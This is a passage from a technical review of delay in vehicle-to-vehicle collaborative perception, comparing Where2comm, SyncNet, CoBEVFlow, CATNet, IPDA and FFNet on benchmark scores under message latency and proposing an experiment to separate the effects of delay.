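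*Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey with its own experiments, comes closer to a fair comparison without compensation. Its tests on V2XSet, a simulated dataset with several collaborators, include both fixed delays and random ones. In the random tests, each agent has its own delay between 0 and 500 ms, with an average of about 250 ms. The survey plots the fixed-delay scores but gives some of the losses in its text:

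| Method | AP@0.7, no delay | AP@0.7, random delay | Relative loss, random delay | Relative loss, fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 74.1 | 41.4 | 44% | 48.6% at 200 ms |
| Late fusion | 63.4 | 30.2 | 52% | 54.4% at 200 ms |
| V2X-ViT | 75.6 | 60.5 | 20% | Under 4% per 100 ms |

For early and late fusion, random delay did slightly less harm than a fixed delay of 200 ms, even though its average was longer. This agrees with the curvature calculation, in which variation in delay raises the strict score once delay has ruined most boxes around moving objects. The result also suggests that conflicts between senders did not lower these methods' scores much at the 0.7 threshold.

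V2X-ViT seems to show the opposite. It loses under 4% per 100 ms of fixed delay, so a fixed delay of 250 ms should lower its accuracy by less than 10%, but random delay lowered it by 20%. Training may explain some of the difference. The survey's networks were trained first on undelayed data and then further with random delays, which can reduce accuracy on fresh messages. The 20% loss is relative to the network before this further training. If the fixed-delay losses are relative to the network after it, the two percentages have different baselines.

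Most other experiments with random delay were not repeated with a fixed delay for comparison. *CATNet* (2026) reports results on OPV2V with pose noise and delays drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. Raising the maximum from 200 to 500 ms reduced the AP@0.5 of V2X-ViT from 0.774 to 0.697. But it raised both the average delay, from 100 to 250 ms, and the standard deviation, from 58 to 144 ms, so the results cannot show whether the longer average or the wider spread caused the drop.

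*Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* draws delays from an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation always equals its mean. Its V2X-Sim test data averages 2.67 agents per sample, including the ego vehicle, which means many samples may have only one collaborator.

Comparing scores between papers does not help show whether irregular delay does more harm than constant delay. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoDynTrust*, tested Where2comm on the part of OPV2V that recreates Culver City. They reported an AP@0.7 of 0.664 with irregular delays averaging 300 ms, whereas Wu, Peng and Yu found 0.196 with a constant 300 ms. The two experiments start from similar scores without delay, 0.786 and 0.805. Differences in traffic speed or in how the experiments handle poses are more likely than irregularity to explain the gap of 0.47 under delay, because it is much larger than any effect of irregularity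 in the matched tests on DAIR-V2X.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

A conclusive test would keep the average delay constant and change only how the delays are arranged. The table gives one possible design, with the message ages of three collaborators in three successive frames:

| Condition | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200, 200, 200 ms | 200, 200, 200 ms | 200, 200, 200 ms |
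| Varying over time | 100, 100, 100 ms | 200, 200, 200 ms | 300, 300, 300 ms |
| Differing between senders | 100, 200, 300 ms | 200, 300, 100 ms | 300, 100, 200 ms |

The average message age is 200 ms in all three conditions. In the last two, each collaborator's message has each age equally often, so the spread of ages is also the same. These two conditions correspond to collaborators that each deliver one message every three frames, either all in the same frame or in turn. Rotating the ages also prevents the most distant sender from always having the oldest message.

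Any difference between the constant condition and the one that varies over time would measure the effect of curvature. The difference between the last two conditions would measure the harm from messages that disagree, which no published test isolates. If disagreement itself does harm, the condition in which delay differs between senders should score lower and produce more ghosts, especially for moving objects that several collaborators can see.

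The same trained network would have to run in all three conditions, and repeating the test with different starting ages would show how much the scores vary by chance. A network that uses earlier messages would also need the same gaps in its history each time. Testing one network that corrects for movement and one that does not would also be useful, since correction removes most of the disagreement. OPV2V and V2XSet both contain scenes with several collaborators, so the experiment would need no new recordings.

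## Where2comm and other methods that assume messages arrive on time

Several of these delay tests use Where2comm, a network that Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022) designed to save bandwidth and tested only with messages that arrive on time. A vehicle using Where2comm sends features only for places where it has probably detected an object and the receiver has not.

### How Where2comm chooses what to send

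The vehicles exchange messages in one or more rounds:

1. Each vehicle computes a BEV feature map and runs a detector on it. The detector's confidence that a cell contains an object, from 0 to 1, becomes that cell's value in the spatial confidence map C.
2. The vehicle computes a request map, R = 1 − C. Low confidence can mean that a cell is empty or that something blocks the view. The vehicle can't tell which, so it requests information in both cases.
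3. In the first round, the vehicles don't have each other's request maps yet. Each one picks the cells where its own confidence is highest, as many as the bandwidth limit allows, and broadcasts their features along with its request map.
4. Each vehicle fuses the features it receives with its own, then computes new confidence and request maps from the result.
5. In later rounds, vehicle i scores each cell for receiver j as C_i · R_j and sends the features of the highest-scoring cells. If it selects no cells for a receiver, it sends that receiver nothing.
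6. After the last round, the detector reads boxes off the fused map.

Suppose the white car can detect a pedestrian hidden from the blue car, and both can detect a parked van:

| Cell contains | White car's confidence | Blue car's confidence | Blue car's request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Van | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Empty road | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

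In the first round, the white car ranks the van first based on its own confidence. In the second, it ranks the pedestrian first because of the blue car's request map.

To fuse the messages, the network uses attention to compare the ego vehicle's features in each cell with those of sender j. It then multiplies the resulting weight by the sender's confidence:

weight of sender j = attention(ego features, sender's features) · C_j

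The network also receives the distance from each sensor to the cell, since a closer sensor usually has a clearer view. Weighting by confidence raised AP@0.5 from 0.398 to 0.473 on OPV2V, where Hu and colleagues used only cameras, but made no difference on V2X-Sim, where they used lidar.

### What the 2022 experiments covered

Hu and colleagues varied the amount of data, the number of rounds and the error in the vehicles' positions. The table gives some of their results on DAIR-V2X, all measured without message delay. The last two columns add the time each message would take to send at two rates from earlier examples: the Shannon capacity of a 10 MHz channel at a SINR of 10, and the rate inferred from CooperScene's times for CoSDH.

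| Features sent | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 | Time at 34.6 Mbit/s | Time at 1.6 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.436 | – | – |
| 2.7 kB | 0.510 | 0.391 | 0.6 ms | 14 ms |
| 49 kB | 0.510 | 0.391 | 11 ms | 0.24 s |
| 0.19 MB | 0.558 | 0.424 | 44 ms | 0.95 s |
| 0.30 MB | 0.585 | 0.445 | 69 ms | 1.5 s |
| 1.55 MB | 0.635 | 0.488 | 0.36 s | 7.7 s |
| 6.45 MB (whole map) | 0.637 | 0.489 | 1.5 s | 32 s |

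Sending about a quarter of the feature map gives almost the same accuracy as sending all of it. But messages of 0.19 MB or less reduced AP@0.7 below what the vehicle achieved alone, even though they arrived on time.

These sizes also don't include the request map. With one 4-byte number for each of 25,200 cells, an uncompressed request map would take 0.1 MB, more than the features in the smaller messages.

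The paper's best-known result is that Where2comm outperformed DiscoNet and V2X-ViT on OPV2V with over 100,000 times less data. It scored higher than V2X-ViT on AP@0.5 (0.401 against 0.398) but lower on AP@0.7 (0.154 against 0.164).

The tests of position error used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.6 m, a distance that a car at 10 m/s covers in 60 ms. Position noise also shifts parked cars, so it is a poor substitute for delay.

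The Where2comm paper reports no tests with late messages in its main text or appendix. In the appendix, Hu and colleagues argue that sending less makes communication problems less likely and that attention can cope with features from different times. They also suggest adding a module that predicts late frames, or giving the network the delay as an input. They tested none of these ideas.

### The time that extra rounds take

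Hu and colleagues found that two or three rounds of communication gave better accuracy than one for the same amount of data. In the two-round version, they used about 20% of the data budget for the first broadcast and 80% for answering requests. This comparison doesn't account for the time each round takes, and the rounds must run one after another because each selection needs the request maps from the previous round.

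In the earlier example of a single message, the white car needed 20 ms for encoding, 15 ms for queueing and 40 ms for transmission. Three rounds with the same total data would still need 40 ms for transmission, but the white car would have to queue three times. If fusing and selecting between rounds takes 20 ms each time, the exchange lasts

20 + 3 × 15 + 2 × 20 + 40 = 145 ms

instead of 75 ms. The white car's last features would then miss the end of the blue car's next sweep by 15 ms and be 230 ms old at fusion instead of 130 ms. This leaves out the time for the blue car's own messages, so the real delay would be longer.

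### Where2comm with late messages

Other researchers have since tested Where2comm with delay. The table gives its scores at an average delay of 300 ms.

| Dataset | Source | Delay | AP@0.5 on time | AP@0.5 at 300 ms | AP@0.7 on time | AP@0.7 at 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V Culver City | Yazgan and colleagues | Irregular | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.786 | 0.664 |
| IRV2V | Wei and colleagues | Irregular | – | 0.510 | – | 0.388 |
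| DAIR-V2X | Wei and colleagues | Irregular | – | 0.702 | – | 0.577 |
| V2V4Real | Kong and colleagues | Fixed | 0.670 | 0.562 | 0.376 | 0.297 |
| DAIR-V2X-Seq | Kong and colleagues | Fixed | 0.684 | 0.597 | 0.485 | 0.416 |

On OPV2V, increasing the average delay to 500 ms reduced AP@0.7 only slightly further, to 0.639. The on-time and 300 ms AP@0.7 scores are identical to those in *CoDynTrust*, so they may not have been measured independently.

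The IRV2V score is hard to interpret. When Wei and colleagues added position noise of 0.1 m and 0.1°, AP@0.5 fell from 0.510 to 0.411, but quadrupling the noise did not lower it further. An error of 0.1 m should hardly matter at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The score without noise may therefore come from a different run or setting, in which case 0.510 could be too high.

With messages 200 ms late, Where2comm's AP@0.7 on V2V4Real fell to 0.302, slightly below the 0.305 of the ego vehicle alone. But even at 400 ms, its AP@0.5 was 0.545, compared with 0.488 for the ego vehicle alone. The late messages evidently still helped the network find vehicles, but made it place them less accurately.

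Where2comm is about as sensitive to delay as other fusion networks. Kong and colleagues list seven fusion networks that lost between 0.082 and 0.096 in AP@0.7 on V2V4Real when the delay rose from 0 to 400 ms, and Where2comm lost 0.085. V2VNet and V2X-ViT lost slightly more, although both include a component for handling delay.

### Is saving bandwidth enough?

A study like this can reasonably leave delay out, because sending less data reduces one cause of delay and frees the channel for other vehicles. *When2com* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) points out that high bandwidth use causes congestion and latency. The CooperScene measurements support this, since larger messages took far longer to arrive.

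Where2comm can also adjust its message size. Hu and colleagues trained one network under many bandwidth limits, so a vehicle could send fewer cells when its link slows.

It is also reasonable to study communication and perception separately. Delay depends on the radio, the traffic and each vehicle's computer, so scores under one assumed delay may not apply to another system. Researchers can first work out what to send and add a correction for delay later. This has worked to some extent. With a 300 ms delay, adding SyncNet, which predicts current features from earlier ones, raised Where2comm's AP@0.7 on OPV2V from 0.664 to 0.706.

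However, a smaller message only shortens transmission (and perhaps queueing, if every vehicle sends less). In the single-message example, the white car's features arrive 45 ms after the blue car's sweep ends, so they are used with the next sweep, when they are 130 ms old. Even if transmission took no time, they would arrive 5 ms after the sweep ends and still be 130 ms old when used. Making them fresher would also require faster encoding or a shorter queue. Even then, they would be 30 ms old because of the capture offset, nearly old enough for the box of a car at 25 m/s to fail the 0.7 IoU threshold.

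Messages small enough to arrive quickly may contain too little information to improve detection much. At 1.6 Mbit/s, a vehicle can send 8 kB in 40 ms, which is enough for 31 cells of 64 uncompressed numbers each, or about two cars. On DAIR-V2X, the tested message sizes on either side of 8 kB raised AP@0.5 by only 0.01 and lowered AP@0.7. Compression would let a vehicle send more cells in the same time, but Hu and colleagues did not use it in these tests.

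Delay can change which message size is best. Without delay, increasing the message from 0.30 to 1.55 MB raises AP@0.5 by 0.051 and AP@0.7 by 0.043. But the larger message takes about 0.29 s longer to send at 34.6 Mbit/s, or roughly three sweeps. On DAIR-V2X-Seq, three extra sweeps of delay lowered Where2comm's AP@0.5 by 0.066 to 0.087 and its AP@0.7 by 0.035 to 0.069, depending on whether the initial delay was zero or one sweep. The larger message could easily be the worse choice. This comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different versions of the dataset and separately trained networks.

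Wei and colleagues tested Where2comm on the IRV2V dataset with an average delay of 300 ms. Its accuracy fluctuated as the vehicles sent more data, instead of rising steadily.

The selection of cells also goes out of date. The white car computes its confidence map at the time of capture, so it sends the cells that contained objects then. If a 4.5 m car is moving at 10 m/s and the message is 300 ms old, the selected cells cover only the rear third of the car's current position. The confidence that Where2comm uses in fusion is just as old, and the formula doesn't reduce it with age. A cell that clearly contained a car 300 ms ago keeps its high confidence after the car has left. Attention might reduce the cell's weight where the ego vehicle has a clear view of empty road, but there is much less information for it to use where the view is blocked, which is where collaboration matters most.

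Selective sending may give Where2comm one advantage when messages are late, because it mostly leaves out old features of empty road that can weaken the ego vehicle's own evidence for a car.

### Which other methods test delay

When2com also saves bandwidth by choosing which agents exchange features. Each agent broadcasts a short summary of its view, and the others compare it with longer summaries of theirs. Agents send full features only if the summaries match well enough, and an agent that already has enough information does not need features from others. The "when" in the name refers to whether an agent needs help, not to timing.

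Liu and colleagues tested When2com on image segmentation and shape recognition, with no late messages. Some agents had noisy images, and choosing partners gave better segmentation than a method that broadcasts to everyone (57.3 against 53.9 on a 100-point overlap score), while sending less than a sixth of the data. Leaving out old messages might help in the same way, but When2com matches agents by the content of their summaries and doesn't account for their age. Agents must also exchange summaries before sending any features, which adds delay.

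Li, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Distilled Collaboration Graph for Multi-Agent Perception*, explicitly assume accurate poses and well-synchronised measurements. They train their network, DiscoNet, to imitate the features of a second network that receives every agent's lidar points merged into one cloud. The merged cloud is a good training target only if all the scans come from the same moment. They also report lower communication latency than earlier methods, but this doesn't show how well DiscoNet detects objects when messages are late.

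Some of the researchers behind Where2comm did test a later system, PragComm, with delayed messages. In *Pragmatic Communication in Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception*, Hu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried delays from 0 to 500 ms on OPV2V. PragComm became less accurate as delay increased but always outperformed a single vehicle, while the methods they compared it with fell below the single vehicle beyond 300 ms. The researchers credit a component that moves old features to where each object should be by now, although the systems also differ in other ways.

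PragComm also uses that component to save bandwidth. Vehicles send less often while objects move steadily, and the receiver estimates the features it did not get. The receiver must also estimate missing features when a message is late, so PragComm's method for deciding what to send already includes the correction for delay.

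## Predicting current features from earlier messages

When a feature map arrives late, the ego vehicle can try to predict the map the sender would compute now. The lightest methods only add the message's age as an input to the network. SyncNet and its successors also store earlier messages and infer movement from them.

### Giving the network the message age

V2VNet corrects each received map before fusing it. A small convolutional network takes the map, the relative pose and the message age, and computes each cell's corrected values from the cells around it.

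V2X-ViT turns the age into a list of numbers called a delay-aware positional encoding. If each cell holds C features, the number for feature c is

p_c(Δt) = sin(Δt / 10000^(2c/C)) for even c, and the cosine of the same expression for odd c

The different periods give each age its own pattern. A trained linear layer transforms the list, and the network adds the result to every cell of the sender's features. Because the addition is the same everywhere, it doesn't move features between cells, and later layers have to learn how to use it.

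A message's age gives the time objects have had to move, but not their speed or direction. Suppose a 200 ms old map contains two identical cars, one parked and one driving at 10 m/s. They look the same in a single lidar sweep, but the moving car is now 2 m further on. A car's heading suggests its direction, and its lane may indicate its speed, but the network's estimate is still a guess.

If half the cars are parked and half drive at 10 m/s, the network could move the box for every 4.5 m long car forward by 1 m. All the boxes would then have an IoU of 0.64, which is above a threshold of 0.5 but below 0.7. If the network didn't move the boxes, those for parked cars would pass at both thresholds and those for moving cars would pass at neither.

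Wei and colleagues object that V2VNet and V2X-ViT use only a single frame, which they consider inadequate for speeds above 20 m/s or delays above 0.3 s. This objection applies more to V2X-ViT than to V2VNet, because V2VNet computes each feature map from five lidar sweeps. At ten sweeps a second, a car driving at 10 m/s moves 4 m between the first and the last, so the map can encode its velocity. Wang and colleagues also trained V2VNet to forecast where objects will go, which should make its feature maps more likely to encode velocity.

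They tested only mild random delays of at most 100 ms. They report that V2VNet performed well but that late fusion performed poorly at the longer delays, even with its boxes moved forward to compensate, because this correction was sensitive to errors in the estimated velocity. A 4.5 m car moving at 10 m/s stays within the 0.7 IoU limit for 79 ms, so almost four fifths of these delays would have needed no correction at that speed.

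Xu and colleagues, who designed V2X-ViT, measured what the age input contributes by itself. These are AP@0.7 scores on V2XSet:

| Delay | Without the encoding | With the encoding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.011 |
| 200 ms | 0.558 | 0.572 | 0.014 |
| 300 ms | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.018 |
| 400 ms | 0.458 | 0.478 | 0.020 |

The gain from the encoding grows with delay but remains small. Between 100 and 400 ms, the score falls by 0.181 without the encoding and by 0.172 with it. Even without it, V2X-ViT at 400 ms scores higher than the ego vehicle alone (0.402), which none of the other fusion methods in the test did. Most of V2X-ViT's robustness to delay must therefore come from other parts of the network.

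Xu and colleagues also ran a test in which larger messages arrived later, a condition few benchmarks include. They calculated each message's delay by dividing its size by a transmission rate of 27 Mbit/s and adding a random delay of up to 200 ms. Early fusion fell to an AP of 28%, while V2X-ViT still performed well with its features compressed 128-fold.

### How SyncNet works

SyncNet, from *Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception*, was the first method built around latency. It predicts both the sender's current features and its current attention map, which holds the weight that each cell of the sender's features gets in fusion. Suppose frames are 200 ms apart and the white car's newest map is 600 ms old:

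1. The blue car has stored the white car's last three maps, which are 1,000, 800 and 600 ms old. The white car doesn't need to resend them.
2. The blue car compares each stored map with its own current features to compute an attention map.
3. Two LSTMs read the stored maps in order. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. One predicts features and the other predicts attention, but both receive both kinds of map.
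4. The LSTMs predict the features and attention for 400 ms ago. They take these predictions as their next input, predict the maps for 200 ms ago, and then those for the present.
5. A final step, called time modulation, blends the predictions with the newest maps that the blue car actually has.

The LSTMs use convolutions at several scales, so they can follow both local changes and movement across a larger area.

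SyncNet predicts the attention weights separately from the features, so it can learn to give less weight to places where its predicted features are likely to be wrong. If the ego vehicle predicted only the features and computed the attention from them, an error in the features would also distort the weights.

Time modulation computes the final features as

F = M · F_predicted + (1 − M) · F_received

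where M is a number between 0 and 1 for each cell. A small network computes M from the two maps and the delay. When the delay is short, objects have barely moved and the prediction can introduce more error than it removes, so M should be low. When the delay is long, the old map is a poor guide and M should be high. SyncNet blends the attention maps in the same way.

The training data is synchronised, so the predicted maps can be compared with the true current ones. Training penalises errors in the predicted features, the attention, the fused map and the final boxes. Long delays made training unstable at first, so the researchers started with short delays and added one frame every ten passes through the data, up to ten frames. They then trained on random delays averaging five frames.

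### The 15.6% gain

The researchers added SyncNet to the fusion network DiscoNet and tested it on V2X-Sim. Across delays of one to ten frames, SyncNet improved AP@0.5 by up to 15.6% and AP@0.7 by up to 12.6% compared with DiscoNet without delay correction. The researchers don't specify in the text at which delay these maximum gains occurred.

V2X-Sim has five frames a second, so the tested delays run from 0.2 to 2 s. A car at 10 m/s moves 2 to 20 m during these delays. The 15.6% is therefore not comparable with results at 300 ms, which falls between delays of one and two frames. DiscoNet alone did worse than a single vehicle at long delays, but with SyncNet it still did better than a single vehicle at 2 s. SyncNet also improved V2VNet's AP@0.5 by up to 11.8%.

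A simpler version with one LSTM, which predicted only the features, already gave a significant improvement. Predicting attention as well mainly improved AP@0.7. Three stored frames worked much better than two, while a fourth added little. The third frame may help partly because it can show whether an object's velocity is changing, while two positions are only enough to estimate the velocity.

### Uneven gaps and regenerated features

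Wei and colleagues object that SyncNet assumes equal time steps. Its LSTMs receive the stored maps in order but without their capture times. If a message is missing, the gap between stored maps is longer than usual, and SyncNet can treat a car's steady movement as acceleration.

*Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* defends rounding delays to whole frames on the grounds that the error is minor if frames are close together. This argument applies to small timing offsets but not to missing frames. SyncNet might be able to fill in missing frames with its own predictions, since it already predicts intermediate frames, but it is designed for stored frames that are consecutive.

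An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that encoding capture times improves detection. They tested a version of CoBEVFlow that moves boxes instead of features, with and without this encoding. On their irregular dataset IRV2V, the encoding raised AP@0.7 from 0.473 to 0.595 at an average delay of 300 ms, and from 0.388 to 0.438 at 500 ms.

CoBEVFlow also criticizes SyncNet for regenerating the whole feature map, which it says adds noise even where nothing has moved. CoBEVFlow avoids this by moving the original features. SyncNet's time modulation partly addresses the problem, since it can keep the received features in some cells and use the prediction in others. How well this works depends on how accurate M is.

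A later comparison on DAIR-V2X supports the concern. At an irregular delay of 300 ms, Yazgan and colleagues obtained an AP@0.7 of 0.622 by correcting the late features only for vehicle movement. Using a recurrent network to predict the complete current map raised the score only to 0.628. Their own design, which limits the network to small corrections, reached 0.640. The recurrent network was not SyncNet and had no time modulation, so SyncNet might do somewhat better.

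Kong and colleagues point out that a sender's history can't show what changed after its last message. If a car brakes during the delay, any prediction from old maps will put it too far ahead. Their method, EgoRefine, therefore uses the ego vehicle's current features to guide the prediction. SyncNet also uses those features, but only to compute attention. Neither method can detect a change in the movement of an object hidden from the ego vehicle.

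### Published and re-run rankings

If these objections were decisive, SyncNet should score clearly below methods that move features. The table compares AP@0.7 at an average irregular delay of 300 ms (Liu and colleagues describe theirs only as an expected delay). SyncNet is combined with Where2comm in every row. CoDynTrust moves features much as CoBEVFlow does, but also reduces the influence of unreliable features. The row for Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IPDA*, comes from tests of a later predictor.

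| Dataset | Source of scores | SyncNet | CoBEVFlow | CoDynTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X | Wei and colleagues | 0.587 | 0.599 | – |
| DAIR-V2X | CoDynTrust paper | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.643 |
| DAIR-V2X | Yazgan and colleagues | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.586 |
| IRV2V | Wei and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.757 | – |
| OPV2V Culver City | Yazgan and colleagues | 0.706 | 0.740 | 0.795 |
| OPV2V | Liu and colleagues | 0.693 | 0.725 | – |

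On real recordings, the ranking of SyncNet, CoBEVFlow and CoDynTrust depends on who ran the test. In the scores Xu and colleagues published for CoDynTrust, it ranks first and SyncNet last, though SyncNet and CoBEVFlow are practically tied. When Yazgan and colleagues re-ran all three methods in 2026, SyncNet came first and CoDynTrust last.

Part of the reversal comes from CoBEVFlow's released code, which moves the features and then sets all those outside the detected objects to zero. Yazgan and colleagues found that removing the zeroing step raised CoBEVFlow's score from 0.597 to 0.611, slightly above SyncNet's 0.606. The score was also 0.611 when they didn't move the features at all, so correcting for movement didn't help in this test. They did not find a similar explanation for CoDynTrust's lower score.

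The ranking also depends on how accurate each method is without delay. In the re-run, delay lowered SyncNet's score from 0.688 to 0.606, a loss of 0.082, and CoBEVFlow's from 0.660 to 0.597, a loss of 0.063. CoBEVFlow also lost less in the published scores (0.037 against 0.067). SyncNet still scored higher under delay in the re-run because it started from a higher score.

SyncNet's and CoBEVFlow's scores on DAIR-V2X never differ by more than 0.012. That is within the variation that Zhao and colleagues found between two training runs on another dataset, so these tests don't establish which is better on real traffic. The scores also don't reflect message size. In the re-run, SyncNet's messages averaged 0.79 MB and CoDynTrust's averaged 1.47 MB, so CoDynTrust's would take about 0.16 s longer to send at 34.6 Mbit/s.

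In simulation, the methods that move features clearly outperform the others. Simulated data has cleaner poses and timing, which makes it easier to match an object between frames and estimate its velocity. DAIR-V2X has noisier calibration, and delay lowers scores less there, so a good correction can improve them less.

### Later predictors

Newer methods account more for uneven timing. DelAwareCol, by Ahmed and colleagues, applies dilated convolutions to a sender's past frames, skipping over some frames to cover a longer period with few layers. It also uses attention between frames, with an encoding of their relative delays. It has no official public code, and Yazgan and colleagues did not include it in their re-run.

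IPDA starts from CoBEVFlow's estimate of where each box should be now, then refines it using the estimates it made for earlier moments. It combines these estimates using attention, based on the distance, change in heading and time gap between them, and moves the features accordingly. Finally, it adjusts the senders' poses so that their boxes for the same object line up, giving less weight to older boxes.

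On DAIR-V2X, Liu and colleagues report an AP@0.7 of 0.678 for IPDA and 0.588 for CoBEVFlow at an average delay of 500 ms. IPDA already led by 0.081 without delay (0.743 against 0.662), so delay added only 0.009 to its lead. On OPV2V, its AP@0.7 lead shrank from 0.069 without delay to 0.057 at 500 ms. Much of IPDA's advantage may therefore come from making the senders' poses consistent rather than from better prediction.

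Their tests of individual components suggest that prediction contributes less than the other components. Adding attention over earlier estimates to a basic version raised AP@0.7 by 0.062 at 100 ms and by 0.085 at 500 ms. The remaining components, which mainly improve agreement between the agents, added 0.109 and 0.097 at the same delays. The basic version scored 0.524 at 300 ms, well below CoBEVFlow's 0.599, so some of these gains may make up for weaknesses in the basic version.

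Their DAIR-V2X results also don't settle the ranking of SyncNet and CoBEVFlow. The AP@0.7 scores at 300 ms are identical to those of Wei and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent test.

Unlike the others, CATNet fuses the collaborators' maps before correcting them for delay. The ego vehicle stores a sequence of these fused maps, and a recurrent network predicts the current map by estimating the movement between successive ones. The ego vehicle's own current features then help correct the prediction. Other components remove noise and select the most useful regions.

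This design could be a weakness when delays differ between senders. If one message is 50 ms old and another 400 ms old, fusing them first puts a moving car in two places on the same map, and a single movement estimate can't correct both. CATNet's equations also don't include capture times, so it treats two stored maps the same way whether they are 100 or 300 ms apart.

Even so, *CATNet* reports good results with random delays. On OPV2V, with pose noise and delays of up to 500 ms, it scored 0.624 AP@0.7, compared with 0.615 for MRCNet, the next best method. It led by more, 0.026, when delays were at most 200 ms. In a separate test with messages missing from the history, which leaves uneven gaps, its score on OPV2V stayed above 78%.

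CATNet's recurrent prediction, like CoBEVFlow, helped much more in simulation than on real data. In tests with delay and noise, adding it to a basic fusion network raised AP@0.7 from 0.384 to 0.678 on the simulated OPV2V dataset, but only from 0.461 to 0.496 on the real-world DAIR-V2X dataset.

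## Moving features along their estimated motion

The ego vehicle can move the late features to where the objects should be by now, instead of predicting a whole new feature map. To do this, it needs the feature flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction the contents of each BEV cell have moved.

Suppose the white car's lidar detects a car driving at 10 m/s, and the grid has 40 cm cells. Between two sweeps 100 ms apart, the car's features move 2.5 cells forward. The flow in those cells is (2.5, 0) per 100 ms, while the flow for road and parked cars is (0, 0). If the blue car fuses the message when it is 300 ms old, it multiplies the flow by 3 and shifts the features 7.5 cells, or 3 m. If the message is 130 ms old, the shift is 3.25 cells. The age doesn't have to be a whole number of sweeps, and the blue car can use a different age for each sender.

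Features can be shifted by forward or backward warping. Forward warping moves the contents of each old cell to their destination. It needs a flow only where the car was, but it must also clear the cells the car has left, or a ghost of the car remains. Backward warping fills each cell of the new map from the old location that the flow at that cell points to. It is a common choice because it leaves no gaps, but it also needs a flow for the road ahead of the car. If only the car's old cells have a flow, the cells beyond its old front bumper are filled with empty road. After a 3 m shift, two thirds of a 4.5 m car would be missing.

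### What steady motion gets wrong

Multiplying a flow by the message age assumes that every object keeps its speed and direction. A braking car breaks this assumption twice. It slows further during the delay, and its estimated speed is already out of date at capture, because two positions only give the average speed between them. If the two captures are h apart, the car brakes at a constant rate a, and the message age is Δt, the moved features end up too far ahead by

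½ · a · Δt · (Δt + h)

Take a 4.5 m car that is travelling at 10 m/s at capture and braking at 6 m/s², with captures 100 ms apart:

| Message age | Not moved: distance behind | IoU | Moved: distance ahead | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.97 m | 0.65 | 0.06 m | 0.97 |
| 200 ms | 1.88 m | 0.41 | 0.18 m | 0.92 |
| 300 ms | 2.73 m | 0.24 | 0.36 m | 0.85 |
| 400 ms | 3.52 m | 0.12 | 0.60 m | 0.76 |
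| 500 ms | 4.25 m | 0.03 | 0.90 m | 0.67 |

Even with the wrong motion model, moving the features keeps the box above an IoU of 0.7 for about 470 ms, compared with 81 ms if they are left in place. Moving them also makes an approaching car that brakes appear too close instead of too far away, which is the safer mistake. A car that accelerates still appears too far back.

Missing messages make the error larger. If the last two captures are 300 ms apart instead of 100 ms, the estimated speed is more out of date, and at an age of 400 ms the error grows from 0.60 to 0.84 m. This larger error is enough to fail the 0.7 threshold, even though the ego vehicle knows every timestamp exactly.

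### FFNet sends a rate of change

A sender can avoid these gaps by estimating the motion itself, since it has all of its own sweeps. It can't know how long the message will take, so it sends a rate of change, which the receiver multiplies by the delay. *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection* describes FFNet, a network that does this for one roadside unit and one vehicle.

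The roadside unit computes a feature map F from its newest sweep. A second network takes the newest two sweeps and outputs F′, the rate at which each number in the map is changing. The unit compresses and sends both. The vehicle then estimates the current map as

F(t) ≈ F + Δt · F′

FFNet changes the numbers in each cell linearly over time. It doesn't move features between cells, despite the name "feature flow". Suppose a feature is 1 in the cells a car covers and 0 elsewhere. The car covers cells 2 to 5 at capture and advances one cell every 100 ms. For a message 100 ms old, the ideal rate of change is +1 per 100 ms in cell 6 and −1 per 100 ms in cell 2. If the message is 200 ms old, the receiving vehicle doubles these changes and gets 2 in cell 6 and −1 in cell 2. Cell 7 stays at 0, although the car now covers it, and cell 3 stays at 1, although the car has left it.

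One rate therefore can't be right for every age. Real features vary more smoothly than this, and the compressed grid has only 36 by 36 cells, each about 2.6 m wide, so a car at 10 m/s takes about a quarter of a second to cross one. The smoother features and the coarse grid should both make a straight line a better approximation over short delays.

The second network can be trained on roadside recordings without labels. From two successive sweeps, it predicts the features one or two frames later, and the training compares this prediction with the features of the sweep that the lidar recorded then. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two feature maps, so it is zero when their values are in the same proportions. Adding the recordings from DAIR-V2X's test portion, for which only raw sensor data is public, improved detection slightly.

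The table gives bird's-eye-view scores for cars on DAIR-V2X. In the "vehicle estimates" columns, the vehicle computes the rate from the last two feature maps it received, and the messages are the same size as FFNet's.

| Delay | AP@0.5, no prediction | AP@0.5, vehicle estimates | AP@0.5, FFNet | AP@0.7, no prediction | AP@0.7, vehicle estimates | AP@0.7, FFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 63.5 | – | 63.5 | 54.2 | – | 54.2 |
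| 100 ms | 60.4 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| 200 ms | 57.9 | – | 63.2 | 48.2 | – | 54.7 |
| 300 ms | 55.8 | 58.0 | 61.2 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| 500 ms | 54.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 46.0 | 49.6 | 51.7 |

Prediction recovers 94% of the AP@0.5 lost to delay at 200 ms, but only 53% at 500 ms. As the example suggests, it recovers less once the delay exceeds the one or two frames for which the network was trained. The vehicle alone scores 52.2, slightly less than it does with uncorrected features that arrive 500 ms late.

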